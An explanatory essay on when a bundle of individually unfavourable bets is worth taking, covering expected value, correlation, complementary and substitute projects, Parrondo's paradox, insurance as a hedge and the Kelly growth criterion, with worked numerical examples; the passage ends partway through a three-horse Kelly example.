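# When a bundle of individually unfavourable bets is worth taking

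## Expected value of one bet and of a set of bets

In decision theory, economics and finance, a bet is any choice with uncertain gains and losses relative to not making it. Buying a lottery ticket, buying a share, planting a crop and funding a research project are all bets. Most people and organisations hold many bets at once. They can use bet-by-bet evaluation, deciding on each bet as if it were the only one, or joint evaluation, considering the likely total outcome of the set.

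A bet is unfavourable if the chooser would refuse it when judging it alone. Some sets made up entirely of unfavourable bets are still worth taking. Finance has used a related idea since Markowitz (1952), in *Portfolio Selection*, proposed that investors judge their holdings by the expected return and spread of the whole. However, a theorem of elementary probability rules out many of the cases in which people claim that unfavourable bets are worth taking together.

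### The basic terms

The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Holden Karnofsky's explainer *Expected Value*, published on Cold Takes, uses a scratch-off ticket with an 80% chance of being worth nothing, a 15% chance of $1, a 4.9999% chance of $10 and a 0.0001% chance of $100,000. The weighted payoffs are $0.15, about $0.50 and $0.10, which add up to about $0.75, so buying the ticket for $1 has an expected value of about −$0.25. Someone who bought a billion independent tickets would spend $1 billion and collect very close to $750 million, an average loss of about 25 cents per ticket, though no single ticket loses that amount.

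Utility measures how much an outcome is worth to the chooser, and it need not rise in proportion to money. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of their wealth in dollars. The first $100 adds 10 units of utility, and the second adds about 4.1.

Such a person is risk-averse, meaning they refuse some bets whose expected money value is positive. With $100, they would refuse a fair coin toss that wins $96 or loses $75, even though its expected value is +$10.50. The toss would leave them with either $196 or $25, whose square roots are 14 and 5. The average, 9.5, is less than 10, the square root of the $100 they already have. People buy insurance at more than its expected payout for the same reason.

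Correlation is the tendency of two payoffs to move together (positive) or in opposite directions (negative). Suppose two bets each win or lose $1 on a fair coin. If both back heads on the same toss, the total is +$2 or −$2. If one backs heads and the other tails, the total is always zero. If the bets are on two separate coins, the correlation is zero, and the total is +$2 a quarter of the time, −$2 a quarter of the time and zero half the time. Correlation changes the spread of the total but not its expected value, which is zero in all three cases.

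### Expected values add

That last fact is general. For any two payoffs X and Y, with ω running over the possible states of the world and Pr[ω] the probability of each:

E[X + Y] = Σ (X(ω) + Y(ω)) · Pr[ω]

= Σ X(ω) · Pr[ω] + Σ Y(ω) · Pr[ω] = E[X] + E[Y]

Meyer (2013) gives this proof in *Linearity of Expectation*. It only rearranges the terms of a sum, so it requires no assumption about correlation. In one of Meyer's examples, n people sit around a turntable that holds n different dishes, and the turntable is spun at random. Either everyone gets their original dish back or nobody does, so each person's result determines everyone else's. Each person still has a 1/n chance, so the expected number who get their dish back is n × 1/n = 1. With ten diners, the actual number is ten with probability 1/10 and zero otherwise.

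Suppose that payoffs are additive, meaning that the total is the sum of what each bet would pay alone, and that the chooser values money linearly, so that each dollar is worth as much as the last. Then a set of bets that each have negative expected value also has negative expected value. Buying a hundred $1 scratch-off tickets loses about $25 on average, whether the tickets are independent or all carry the same prize.

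Under the same two assumptions, any set with positive expected value must therefore contain at least one bet that has positive expected value by itself. Someone who recommends a set while admitting that every bet in it loses on average has to say which assumption fails.

Markowitz pointed out that the expected return on a portfolio is a weighted average of the expected returns on its securities, so an investor who cares only about expected return should put everything into the security with the highest. He rejected that rule because sensible people diversify, and he brought in variance, the average squared distance of a payoff from its expected value. The variance of a total, unlike its expected value, depends on the correlations between its parts. He also noted that the single-security result assumes that what an investor expects from each security does not depend on the rest of the portfolio.

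The theorem covers only sums. Meyer warns students not to assume that the expected value of a product equals the product of the expected values. For example, if X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, E[X] · E[X] is 0 but E[X · X] is 1. When the winnings of one bet become the stake of the next, the returns multiply, so these bets need separate treatment.

### Four reasons to refuse a bet

People use "unfavourable" for at least four different complaints, and a set can cure only some of them.

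**Negative expected value.** The $1 scratch-off ticket is the plain case. More tickets make things worse.

Many bets look bad because they will probably fail, but such a bet can still have positive expected value. *Hits-Based Giving*, which describes the approach of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, compares two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of accomplishing nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The funder regards the two as equally promising. In 2016, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it wrote that it was open to work more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough. It compared this approach to venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures.

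For a funder that counts only deaths prevented, holding many risky grants does not justify them, because it makes a success likely without raising the average per grant. Twenty independent grants of the risky kind have about an 88% chance of at least one success and prevent 10,000 deaths on average, or 500 per grant, the same as a single grant made alone. If each risky grant instead had a 10% chance of preventing 4,000 deaths, twenty of them would prevent 8,000 on average, compared with 10,000 for twenty of the sure kind.

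The estimates of each grant's chance of success may be too high. Coefficient Giving suspects that its own models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants. Open Philanthropy based its case partly on historical successes, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, and acknowledged that survivorship bias might make the record look better than it was. Making more grants does not average out errors that run in the same direction. If every grant has a 5% chance of success instead of the estimated 10%, the expected total is half the estimate.

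The square-root chooser refused a coin toss worth +$10.50 on average because of its risk. When risk is the reason for refusing a bet, the rest of the set can matter a great deal, because other bets may offset or dilute the loss. The best-known example, though a disputed one, is a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who turned down one favourable coin bet but would have taken a hundred.

**Unclear probabilities.** Suppose a ticket costs 0.45 and pays 1 if some event happens, and the chooser can say only that the chance is between 30% and 70%. The expected gain is then between −0.15 and +0.25. A cautious person may refuse the ticket without believing that it loses on average.

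### Two tickets on one event

Suppose you believe that an event is 70% likely. One prediction market, where people trade tickets on future events, sells a YES ticket for 0.45 that pays 1 if the event happens. Another sells a NO ticket for 0.45 that pays 1 if it does not.

| Purchase | Gain if the event happens (70%) | Gain if it does not (30%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
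| YES | +0.55 | −0.45 | +0.25 |
| NO | −0.45 | +0.55 | −0.15 |
| Both | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

Taken alone, NO is a bad bet by your own estimate. But the pair costs 0.90 and pays 1 whatever happens, so any buyer, however cautious, can accept it for a certain gain of 0.10.

A chooser who would accept the pair may still prefer YES alone. One who cares only about expected value does better by dropping NO, since YES alone gains 0.25 on average. With 0.90 to spend, two YES tickets gain 0.50 on average, while the pair gains 0.10. NO protects against the 30% chance of losing 0.45, but only a fairly cautious chooser would want that protection at this price. Suppose the square-root chooser has $90 and can buy either 100 YES tickets or 100 pairs. The YES tickets leave them with $145 or $45, an average utility of about 10.4. The pairs leave them with exactly $100, a utility of 10. So this chooser,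 who refused the coin toss, would still take YES alone. Someone for whom ending with $45 would be a disaster would take the pairs.

The example also assumes that your probabilities for the event and its failure add up to 100%. If you gave each a 40% chance, both tickets would seem to have an expected value of −0.05, and you would turn down a certain gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* centres on the reverse case, in which someone whose betting odds violate the laws of probability can face a set of bets, each fair by those odds, that together guarantee a loss. In such cases the set is better or worse than its parts suggest because the chooser has misjudged the individual bets.

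Real price gaps of this kind are smaller than 0.10. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, matched over 100,000 events across ten trading venues and found that equivalent markets differed in price by 2–4% on average after allowing for trading costs. These gaps persist partly because traders must lock up money on both venues until the event resolves. The two tickets may also cover slightly different events. For New York's highest temperature, Kalshi uses the weather station in Central Park and Polymarket uses the one at LaGuardia Airport, so a trader with YES on one and NO on the other could lose both. If the pair costs 0.97, a 3% chance of losing both is enough to wipe out the expected gain.

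Locked capital seems to matter even within one venue. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) studies Polymarket events in which exactly one of several outcomes can win. A full set of YES tickets always pays 1, but a trader who buys it for less must wait for settlement to collect. A conversion tool lets traders cash in some sets of NO tickets early. Of an estimated $1.12 million in arbitrage profit, all but about $32,000 came through the tool. This fits the view that traders care when a guaranteed gain arrives, though the comparison does not isolate the effect of waiting.

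### Acceptable sets and the best set

A set of bets is acceptable if it beats doing nothing, and best if it beats every other available set. In the two-market example, the pair is acceptable but YES alone is best, at least for someone who cares only about expected value. People who argue for judging the portfolio often show that a set is acceptable and then treat every bet in it as justified.

The drop test guards against this by removing any bet whose marginal contribution is negative. A bet's marginal contribution is the value of the set with the bet minus the value of the set without it. For NO it is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15, which equals its expected value alone. The two are always equal when payoffs are additive and value is linear in money. The World Bank's *Economic Analysis of Investment Operations* applies the same rule to development projects. Under that rule, analysts should drop any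 independent component with negative net present value, even if the project as a whole has a positive one. Net present value is benefits minus costs, with later sums discounted to today's worth.

When a project's components interact, the manual requires analysts to appraise every combination of them. A dam may provide electricity, irrigation and recreation, which can compete for the same water at different times of year. Analysts must then appraise each use alone, each pair and all three together, which makes seven alternatives. In the manual's numerical illustration, components A, B and C are worth 100, 150 and 80 alone, a sum of 330, but 350 together. A and B without C are worth 260, so C adds 90 to the set, more than its value alone. If C's own value were −5 and the interactions were unchanged, C would still add 5, so it would be worth including in the set even though it would fail alone.

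Checking one member at a time is not enough in such cases. Suppose two machine parts cost 6 each and together earn 10, but neither earns anything without the other. Removing one part turns a loss of 2 into a loss of 6, so each part seems worth keeping, yet removing both eliminates the loss. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a stranger example, taken from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve eat as many as she likes, but if she eats infinitely many she must leave the Garden. Each piece is worth eating, but eating them all is catastrophic because she is expelled.

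The drop test has one exception. If a seller offers YES and NO only as a pair, at 0.90, the choice is between +0.10 and nothing, so the pair is worth taking even though it includes the bad half. This holds only if the pair can't be split. If you can resell the NO ticket for more than the 0.30 it is worth to you, reselling it is better, and the drop test applies after all.

### When a set can be better than its parts suggest

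Philosophers call the assumption that a collection of bets is worth the sum of its members' separate values the package principle. It can fail, or the separate values can mislead, under these conditions:

- **The payoffs interact.** Holding one bet changes what another pays, or placing it changes the other's chances. Hájek imagines betting on an election when his wife hates political betting, which makes a bet on her good mood a worse one. The effect can also run the other way.
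- **Value is not linear in money.** In another of Hájek's cases, two prizes are each too small to buy a bus ticket but together are enough. This can also count against a set: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus and would risk $2 on either of two bets, but not on both.
- **Risk was the reason for refusing.** Bets that offset one another, or many independent ones, can make the total acceptable to a risk-averse chooser.
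- **Stakes compound.** Returns then multiply, and the rule for sums does not apply.
- **Choices come linked.** A poor bet may be the only way to reach a good one, or part of a package that nobody will split.
- **The probabilities are unclear or inconsistent.** The total may be certain even when the chances of each part are not.

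## Payoffs that depend on each other

When one bet changes what another pays, every bet in a set can have negative expected value alone while the set has positive expected value. This does not require the chooser to dislike risk. For example, a town might consider building a bridge and a road to it. Nobody can reach the bridge without the road, and the road leads nowhere else. Each costs 3 and is worth nothing alone, but together they are worth 10. Building only one loses 3, while building both costs 6 and yields a net gain of 4.

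### Complements

Let v(S) be the expected value of making exactly the bets in a set S, compared with doing nothing. The marginal contribution of a bet i to S is then v(S with i) − v(S). Two bets are complements if having one raises the marginal contribution of the other, and substitutes if having one lowers it. The town's road contributes −3 if there is no bridge and 4 − (−3) = 7 if there is one.

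Most real projects can also fail. Suppose the town must pay for both parts in advance and each has an independent 80% chance of success. Both succeed 64% of the time, so the project returns 6.4 on average, a gain of 0.4. If each part has a 70% chance, both succeed only 49% of the time and the project loses 1.1 on average. Long chains of complements are therefore fragile. Ten independent parts with a 90% chance each will all succeed only about 35% of the time.

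Correlation can also change the project's expected value, because the bridge and the road pay only if both succeed, which makes the return a product of the two outcomes. If both depend on the same thing, such as a friendly government staying in office, they succeed or fail together. With a 70% chance of success, the project then gains 1 on average, whereas it would lose 1.1 if each part had an independent 70% chance.

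### Substitutes

Parallel attempts at one goal have the opposite problem. Suppose a vaccine is worth 100 to a funder, a second vaccine adds nothing, and each research team costs 10 and has an independent 30% chance of success. Any one team alone has an expected value of 30 − 10 = +20.

| Teams funded | Chance of at least one success | Value of the set | Added by the last team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | +20.0 | +20.0 |
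| 2 | 51.0% | +31.0 | +11.0 |
| 3 | 65.7% | +35.7 | +4.7 |
| 4 | 76.0% | +36.0 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 83.2% | +33.2 | −2.8 |
| 10 | 97.2% | −2.8 | −8.8 |

The fifth team is as good as the first, but if it succeeds, one of the first four will probably have succeeded too. Ten teams, each worth +20 if funded alone, are worth −2.8 if all are funded together.

Positive correlation hurts here. If all the teams rely on the same theory, and so succeed or fail together, the second team adds nothing and costs 10. If they work on rival theories that cannot both be right, the second team adds a full 20. A funder who can wait may also fund one team at a time and stop at the first success. As long as one team's failure doesn't change the next team's chances, each team is worth +20 when its turn comes.

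The same issue affects the risky grants in Coefficient Giving's comparison. If twenty of them all aimed to save the same 5,000 people, they would prevent about 4,400 deaths on average instead of 10,000.

### Why expected values still add

Linearity of expectation still holds. It applies to the sum of two given payoffs, but building the road changes the bridge's payoff. Adding the two stand-alone values gives −6, which is the value of building a bridge in one town and a road in another.

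The values do add if each bet is measured in the presence of the ones already counted. Counting the bridge first gives −3, and the road then adds 7, for a total of 4. In general, for bets numbered 1 to n:

v({1, …, n}) = Σ [v({1, …, i}) − v({1, …, i − 1})]

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the value of the full set remains.

When payoffs depend on each other, valuing every bet as if it came last gives the wrong total. The road department can truthfully claim that its road turned a loss of 3 into a gain of 4, an improvement of 7, and the bridge department can claim the same for its bridge. Their claims add up to 14, but the project gains only 4. With substitutes, the total is too low. Each of two vaccine teams adds 11 to the other, which makes 22, but the pair is worth 31.

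### Dividing the credit

The road's contribution to the gain of 4 depends on the order in which the town counts the road and the bridge. The road adds 7 if the town counts it after the bridge and −3 if the town counts it first. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is the average of a member's marginal contributions over all possible orders. For the road this is (7 − 3)/2 = 2, and the bridge also gets 2.

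Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never adds anything gets nothing, and a member's share of two separate projects combined is the sum of its shares in each. These are reasonable conditions for a fair division, but they don't describe the road's effect on the project. Suppose the road costs 6 instead of 3, so that the project gains 1. The Shapley value gives the bridge 2 and the road −1. If the town instead divides the return of 10 in proportion to costs, the bridge gains about 0.33 after costs and the road about 0.67. The road looks like a bad investment under the first rule and a good one under the second, but the town's options are the same in both cases, and building the bridge without the road would turn the gain of 1 into a loss of 3.

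A bet can also have a positive Shapley value even though dropping it would raise the bundle's total. Five vaccine teams are worth 33.2 together, and by symmetry each has a Shapley value of 6.6, but dropping any one of them would raise the total to 36.0. Shapley values are useful for splitting a bill or a prize among several people, but they do not replace the drop test.

### Parrondo's paradox

It is easy to see that the payoffs of the bridge and the road depend on each other. The dependence is much harder to see in a pair of gambling games that the physicist Juan Parrondo devised to illustrate the flashing ratchet. Harmer and Abbott (1999) simulated the games and brought them to a wider audience in *Parrondo's Paradox*. The flashing ratchet is a physical system in which randomly jiggling particles sit on a slight slope. The particles drift downhill if a sawtooth-shaped force field stays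 on or stays off, but switching the field on and off can move them uphill.

In both games each play wins or loses one unit.

- Game A wins with probability 0.495.
- Game B depends on the player's capital. If the capital is a multiple of 3, the player tosses a bad coin, which wins with probability 0.095. Otherwise the player tosses a good coin, which wins with probability 0.745.

On average, the player loses 0.01 per play of game A. In game B, the player loses an average of 0.81 per toss of the bad coin and gains 0.49 per toss of the good one. If the player's capital were a multiple of 3 exactly a third of the time, they would gain about 0.057 per play of B. But they toss the bad coin more often than that, because a player with 9 units falls to 8 with probability 0.905 and then returns to 9 with probability 0.745.

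To find how often the bad coin comes up, let π₀, π₁ and π₂ be the long-run shares of plays that begin with a capital that leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. A player arrives at remainder 1 by winning from 0 or losing from 2, and at remainder 2 by losing from 0 or winning from 1. In the steady state, where the shares no longer change:

π₁ = 0.095π₀ + 0.255π₂

π₂ = 0.905π₀ + 0.745π₁

Setting π₀ to 1 for the moment gives π₁ ≈ 0.402 and π₂ ≈ 1.205. The shares have to add up to 1, so dividing all three by their sum, 2.607, gives π₀ ≈ 0.3836, π₁ ≈ 0.1543 and π₂ ≈ 0.4621. The expected gain per play of B is therefore:

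0.3836 × (−0.81) + 0.6164 × 0.49 ≈ −0.0087

B would break even if the player tossed the bad coin 37.7% of the time. At 38.4%, it is a losing game.

Now let the player toss a fair coin before each turn to choose between A and B. The chance of winning becomes the average of the two games' chances, which is 0.295 at multiples of 3 and 0.62 elsewhere. The same two equations with these numbers give π₀ ≈ 0.3451, and the expected gain per play is:

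0.3451 × (−0.41) + 0.6549 × 0.24 ≈ +0.0157

Berresford and Rockett's *Parrondo's Paradox* (2003) gives the same values for $1 stakes: −1 cent for A, about −0.87 cents for B and about +1.57 cents for the mixture.

| What the player does | Share of B turns with the bad coin | Gain per A turn | Gain per B turn | Gain per turn overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | – | −0.0100 | – | −0.0100 |
| Only B | 38.4% | – | −0.0087 | −0.0087 |
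| Random mixture | 34.5% | −0.0100 | +0.0414 | +0.0157 |

Game A loses just as much in the mixture as it does alone, but it scatters the player's capital, which breaks the loop between a multiple of 3 and the number below it. Parrondo and Dinís (2014), in *Brownian motion and gambling*, call this mechanism "reorganisation of trends". The overall gain is the plain average of −0.0100 for A and +0.0414 for B, so expected values add here as well, provided B's is measured while A is also being played.

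At the level of single tosses, there isn't much mystery in this "money for free", though Harmer and Abbott left its source as an unsolved problem. B bundles an even-money bet on a coin that wins 74.5% of the time with a terrible bet. Parrondo and Dinís point out that a single player who can see their own capital and choose freely does best by playing A when the capital is a multiple of 3 and B otherwise. With these numbers, that strategy gains about 0.31 per play, some twenty times as much as the random mixture.

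### When the reversal happens

Few pairs of losing games behave like this, and even Parrondo's stop working if the details change. Ethier and Lee (2009), in *Limit theorems for Parrondo's paradox*, explain the random mixture geometrically. Each game is a pair of numbers, the chance of winning when the player's capital is a multiple of 3 and the chance otherwise. Without the small bias of 0.005 against the player, A is (0.5, 0.5), B is (0.1, 0.75), and both are fair. Their average is (0.3, 0.625). A game that wins 30% of the time at multiples of 3 needs to win only about 60.4% of the time elsewhere to be fair, so the mixture favours the player. The fair games lie on a curve, and the straight line between A and B passes through the winning region.

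A small bias makes both games slightly unfavourable, but a random mixture of them still wins on average. Once the bias exceeds about 0.013, the mixture loses too.

The order of the games also matters. Ethier and Lee prove that for a small enough bias the patterns AAB, ABB and AABB win, but strict alternation, ABABAB…, does not. This contradicts Harmer and Abbott, who wrote that the games win in any alternating order, and Berresford and Rockett, who list strict alternation among the winning combinations. Without any bias, strict alternation exactly breaks even, because the player still tosses the bad coin on 5/13 of the B turns, the same share as in B alone. Any bias then makes the pattern lose.

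A player would also need many plays to notice the gain. Over the first 100 plays, the random mixture gains about 1.3 units on average, while Ethier and Lee's variance formula implies a standard deviation of about 9 units.

### A state that one bet changes and the other depends on

The reversal is possible because one game's payoff depends on a state that the other game changes, here the remainder of the player's capital. Two ordinary biased coins share no such state, so alternating between them only averages two losses.

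The odds need not depend on the player's capital. *New paradoxical games based on Brownian ratchets* (Parrondo, Harmer and Abbott, 2000) replaces game B with one whose odds depend on whether the player won or lost the last two plays. The two losing games can still combine into a winning one, but only if the bias is below 1/168 (about 0.006). The effect doesn't require chance either. In one of Berresford and Rockett's examples, the first game pays $1 if the player's winnings are even and nothing if they are odd, and the second does the opposite. Either game alone pays at most $1 in total, however long the player continues, but alternating them pays $1 on every play.

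Crop rotation has the same structure. Suppose a farmer loses 1 in a year of growing clover, gains 5 in a year of growing wheat after clover, and loses 2 in a year of growing wheat after wheat. Growing only clover loses 1 a year and growing only wheat loses 2. Alternating them gains 2 a year on average, because wheat depletes the nitrogen in the soil, which is the state here, and clover restores it.

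Choosing the better game one turn at a time can lose money even if the chooser knows the current state exactly. Parrondo and Dinís analyse a very large group of players in which a random half play on each turn, all at the same game. A planner who knows everyone's capital picks the game with the higher average payoff on the next turn. That game is B as long as fewer than 38.46% of the players hold a multiple of 3, and under repeated play of B this share settles at 38.36%. After a few turns the planner therefore chooses B forever, losing 0.0087 per play because A would lose 0.0100 on the next turn. A planner who picks at random makes money, because the turns spent on A keep the group in a state where B is profitable. A single player avoids this trap by responding to their own capital, but the planner has to choose one game for everybody.

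A bet with no expected gain or loss of its own can replace A. Parrondo and Dinís describe a version by the physicist Raúl Toral in which, instead of playing A, a randomly chosen player gives one unit to another. These transfers leave the group's total capital unchanged, but mixing them at random with B, which loses when played alone, makes the total grow.

### Parrondo's paradox and investment

Harmer and Abbott called the effect on stock market models an "interesting open question" and speculated that trading costs might play the part that energy plays in the ratchet. The physical side of the idea has since developed considerably. *Chaos and Parrondo's paradox* (Pires, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which alternating between two chaotic systems produces an orderly one. The investment side has met much more scepticism. *Parrondo's Paradox*, a textbook chapter from DePauw University,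 denies that the paradox lets anyone make money by combining two losing stocks or by alternating between blackjack and roulette, arguing that Parrondo had to choose the games and the bias with care.

I think the missing state is the bigger problem.

A share's payoff does not depend on what the investor held last week or on whether their wealth is a multiple of some number. Some shares may go through good and bad phases, but a small investor's trades do not move a share from one phase to the other. An investor who can recognise the phases should hold the share only in the good ones, like the single player who avoids the bad coin. An investor who cannot recognise them, and switches between two shares at random, earns the average of their expected returns, which is negative if both are negative.

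Some claims that losing investments can combine into a winner use "losing" in a different sense. University of Colorado Boulder's *Rebalancing Investments Can Turn Losers Into Winners, CU Prof Says* (2010) reports on a paper in which the finance professor Michael Stutzer linked Parrondo's paradox to rebalancing, the practice of regularly trading back to fixed portfolio shares. Each of the two investments in his scenario was more likely to lose real income than to gain it but, as with the risky grants, could still have a positive expected value. *Diversification Returns, Rebalancing Returns and Volatility Pumping* (2015) warns that misleading claims about the benefits of rebalancing are likely to leave investors with too little diversification and excessive transaction costs.

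## Hedges and stakes that compound

Combining bets can help even when no bet changes what another pays. This can happen when the chooser dislikes risk or must stake tomorrow whatever is left from today. Insurance, which loses its buyers money on average, is a common example.

### A losing bet inside a risky position

Suppose someone has wealth of 100 and a 10% chance of losing 90 of it in a fire. Their utility is the natural logarithm of their wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. An insurer offers to cover the whole loss for a premium of 12. The expected loss is 9, so the buyer loses 3 on average by taking the policy.

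The two positions are easiest to compare by their certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good as a gamble. For log utility it is *e* raised to the average of the logarithms:

Uninsured: exp(0.9 × ln 100 + 0.1 × ln 10) ≈ 79.4

Insured: 88

The owner should buy, and would pay up to 20.6 for the cover. Suppose someone with a sure 100 and no house could buy the same contract. They would end with 88 nine times out of ten and 178 otherwise, which is worth only 94.4 to them, so they should refuse. The contract and its expected loss are the same for both, but only the house owner is poor when it pays out.

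A hedge is a bet that pays when the rest of one's position does badly, and a short derivation gives its value. Let W be the chooser's uncertain wealth without the bet, X the bet's payoff, and ε the fraction of the bet that they take. Expected utility is then E[u(W + εX)]. As ε rises from zero, it changes at the rate E[u′(W)X], where u′(W) is marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit of money. The covariance of two quantities, Cov(A, B) = E[AB] − E[A]E[B], is positive if they tend to be high together. So a small stake in X is worth taking if

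E[u′(W)X] = E[u′(W)] · E[X] + Cov(u′(W), X) > 0

The first term is the bet's expected value multiplied by how much the chooser values extra money on average. The second, the covariance, is positive if the bet tends to pay when money matters most. For log utility, u′(W) is 1/W, which is 0.01 if the house survives and 0.1 if it burns, or 0.019 on average. The policy's first term is 0.019 × (−3) = −0.057 and its covariance is +0.729, which far outweighs the expected loss.

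The covariance is zero if the chooser values money linearly, if W is certain, or if X is independent of W. In all of those cases a bet must have positive expected value to be worth taking. For example, the risk of a fire is no reason to buy a lottery ticket with negative expected value, because the lottery is independent of the fire.

So a risk-averse person who starts from sure wealth, like someone who values money linearly, can gain from a set of additive bets only if at least one of them has positive expected value. A set made up entirely of losing bets makes sense only for someone who already carries risk, such as a house owner who buys both fire and flood insurance.

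The rule applies to small stakes because a hedge weakens as it grows. Each extra unit of cover leaves the owner richer after a fire, so the next unit is worth less. Under full cover, the owner's wealth is 88 with or without a fire, so the covariance is zero and another unit of cover would bring only its expected loss. The owner does best to insure about 72% of the loss, ending with 91.4 without a fire and 66 after one. That position is worth 88.5, compared with 88 under full cover.

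### What correlation does

Someone with log utility and a sure wealth of 250 can bet on a fair coin to win 150 or lose 100. The bet has an expected value of +25, but it would leave them with either 400 or 150. The certainty equivalent is √(400 × 150) ≈ 244.9, which is less than 250, so they refuse because of the risk.

If they can place two such bets, everything depends on how the coins are related.

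| The two bets are on | Final wealth | Standard deviation | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of one coin | 300 for certain | 0 | 300 |
| Independent coins | 550 (25%), 300 (50%), 50 (25%) | 177 | 223 |
| The same side of one coin | 550 (50%), 50 (50%) | 250 | 166 |

The expected gain is 50 in every row. The first pair combines two bets this person would refuse individually into a sure profit, but two independent bets are worse for them than one. At this size, a pair beats doing nothing only if the correlation between the bets is below about −0.38, so independence is not enough. A long run of independent bets raises further problems.

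The standard deviations in the table come from Markowitz's formula for the variance of a portfolio:

Var = Σᵢ Σⱼ XᵢXⱼσᵢⱼ

Here Xᵢ is the share of the portfolio in holding i, and σᵢⱼ is the covariance of the returns on holdings i and j, or the variance if i and j are the same. The formula also works with amounts of money in place of shares. Each coin bet has a variance of 125² = 15,625. Two together have a variance of 2 × 15,625 × (1 + ρ), where ρ is their correlation. This gives 0, 31,250 or 62,500 when ρ is −1, 0 or 1. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

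A portfolio of 60 holdings has 60 variance terms but 3,540 covariance terms, so its overall variance depends mostly on the covariances. In a passage reproduced in McGraw Hill's *Economics (McConnell) AP Edition, 19th Edition*, Markowitz compares 60 railway securities with the same number spread across railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing. The railway portfolio is less diversified because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time.

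Markowitz (1976), in *Markowitz Revisited*, calls the limit on diversification the "law of the average covariance". Suppose every holding has a standard deviation of 20% and every pair has a correlation of 0.3. A portfolio of ten equal holdings has a standard deviation of 12.2% and one of a hundred has 11.1%, but adding more holdings cannot bring it below about 11%. An investor must also estimate these correlations, and can get them badly wrong.

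Variance is only a rough guide to expected utility. For log utility, a common approximation to the certainty equivalent is expected wealth minus the variance divided by twice expected wealth. It works well for the single coin bet, giving 246.6 when the true value is 244.9. For two independent bets it gives 248 when the true value is 223, because it gives too little weight to the one-in-four chance of ending with only 50.

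### Kelly's growth criterion

So far the chooser has bet only once. An investor who reinvests multiplies their capital by a new factor in each round, and this changes which bets are worth taking.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who receives tips about results over a noisy wire and can still bet at even money. Suppose the tips are right 60% of the time. Staking everything on every bet maximises the gambler's expected capital, which after ten bets is about 6.2 times the starting amount. That average comes from a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times the starting amount and a 99.4% chance of having nothing.

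If the gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction f each time, each win multiplies their capital by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, to which the law of large numbers applies. In the long run, the growth rate per bet settles at

g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The growth rate is highest at f = 0.2, where capital grows by about 2.0% per bet. At f = 0.5 the rate is −3.4%, so the gambler's capital shrinks towards zero even though each bet increases it by 10% on average. Kelly showed that a gambler who uses the best fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone using a different fixed fraction and stay ahead.

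This criterion amounts to maximising expected log utility at each bet, but Kelly said that it had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He imagined a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. That gambler's gains add instead of multiplying, so each week he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected value.

### Backing a horse that loses on average

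Suppose two horses race, and the first has a 70% chance of winning. A winning bet returns 2 per unit staked on the first horse and 3 per unit on the second, including the stake. A bet on the first horse gains 40% on average (0.7 × 2 = 1.4), and a bet on the second loses 10% (0.3 × 3 = 0.9). The table gives stakes and wealth as multiples of the bettor's capital.

| Strategy | Stake on first | Stake on second | Wealth if first wins | Wealth if second wins | Log growth per race |
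|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best stake on the first horse alone | 0.40 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.082 |
| Best stakes on both | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.204 |
| Equal payout whoever wins | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.182 |

Over ten races at these growth rates, backing the first horse alone multiplies capital by about 2.3, and backing both multiplies it by about 7.7. The covariance rule explains the difference, because the second horse pays when the bettor is poorer from losing the bet on the first.

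But this example doesn't prove much, because the odds are generous enough to guarantee a profit. As the last row shows, a bettor who splits their money 60:40 gains 20% whichever horse wins, just as the buyer of the two prediction-market tickets did. A sure gain is available whenever a payout of 1 on every horse costs less than 1 in total, and here it costs 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 0.83. In a two-horse race without a sure gain, backing both horses never produces higher growth than the bettor could get from the better single bet or from holding cash.

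With three horses, a bet that loses on average can help even if no sure gain exists. Kelly noticed this when he considered a racetrack that keeps part of the money. A gambler there, he wrote, may make some bets for which "the expected gain is negative", which the "classical gambler" never does. *Single-Event Multinomial Full Kelly via Implicit State Positions* (Long, 2026) gives a simple way to find these bets. Let p be the probability that a horse wins and q the price of a payout of 1, which is one divided by the total return per unit staked. The bettor sorts the horses from highest to lowest p/q and adds them one at a time, as long as the next horse's p/q exceeds c, the share of capital they would currently hold back as cash. Here c is (1 − the sum of p)/(1 − the sum of q), summed over the horses already included. The stake on each included horse, as a share of capital, is p − cq, using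 the final value of c.

Suppose the horses have winning chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and return 2.5, 3 and 3.

1. The first horse has p/q = 1.5, which exceeds the starting value c = 1. Including it lowers c to 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.667.
2. The second has p/q = 0.9, so it loses 10% on average. But 0.9 exceeds 0.667, so the bettor backs it as well, and c falls to 0.375.
3. The third has p/q = 0.3, which is below 0.375, so the bettor leaves it out.

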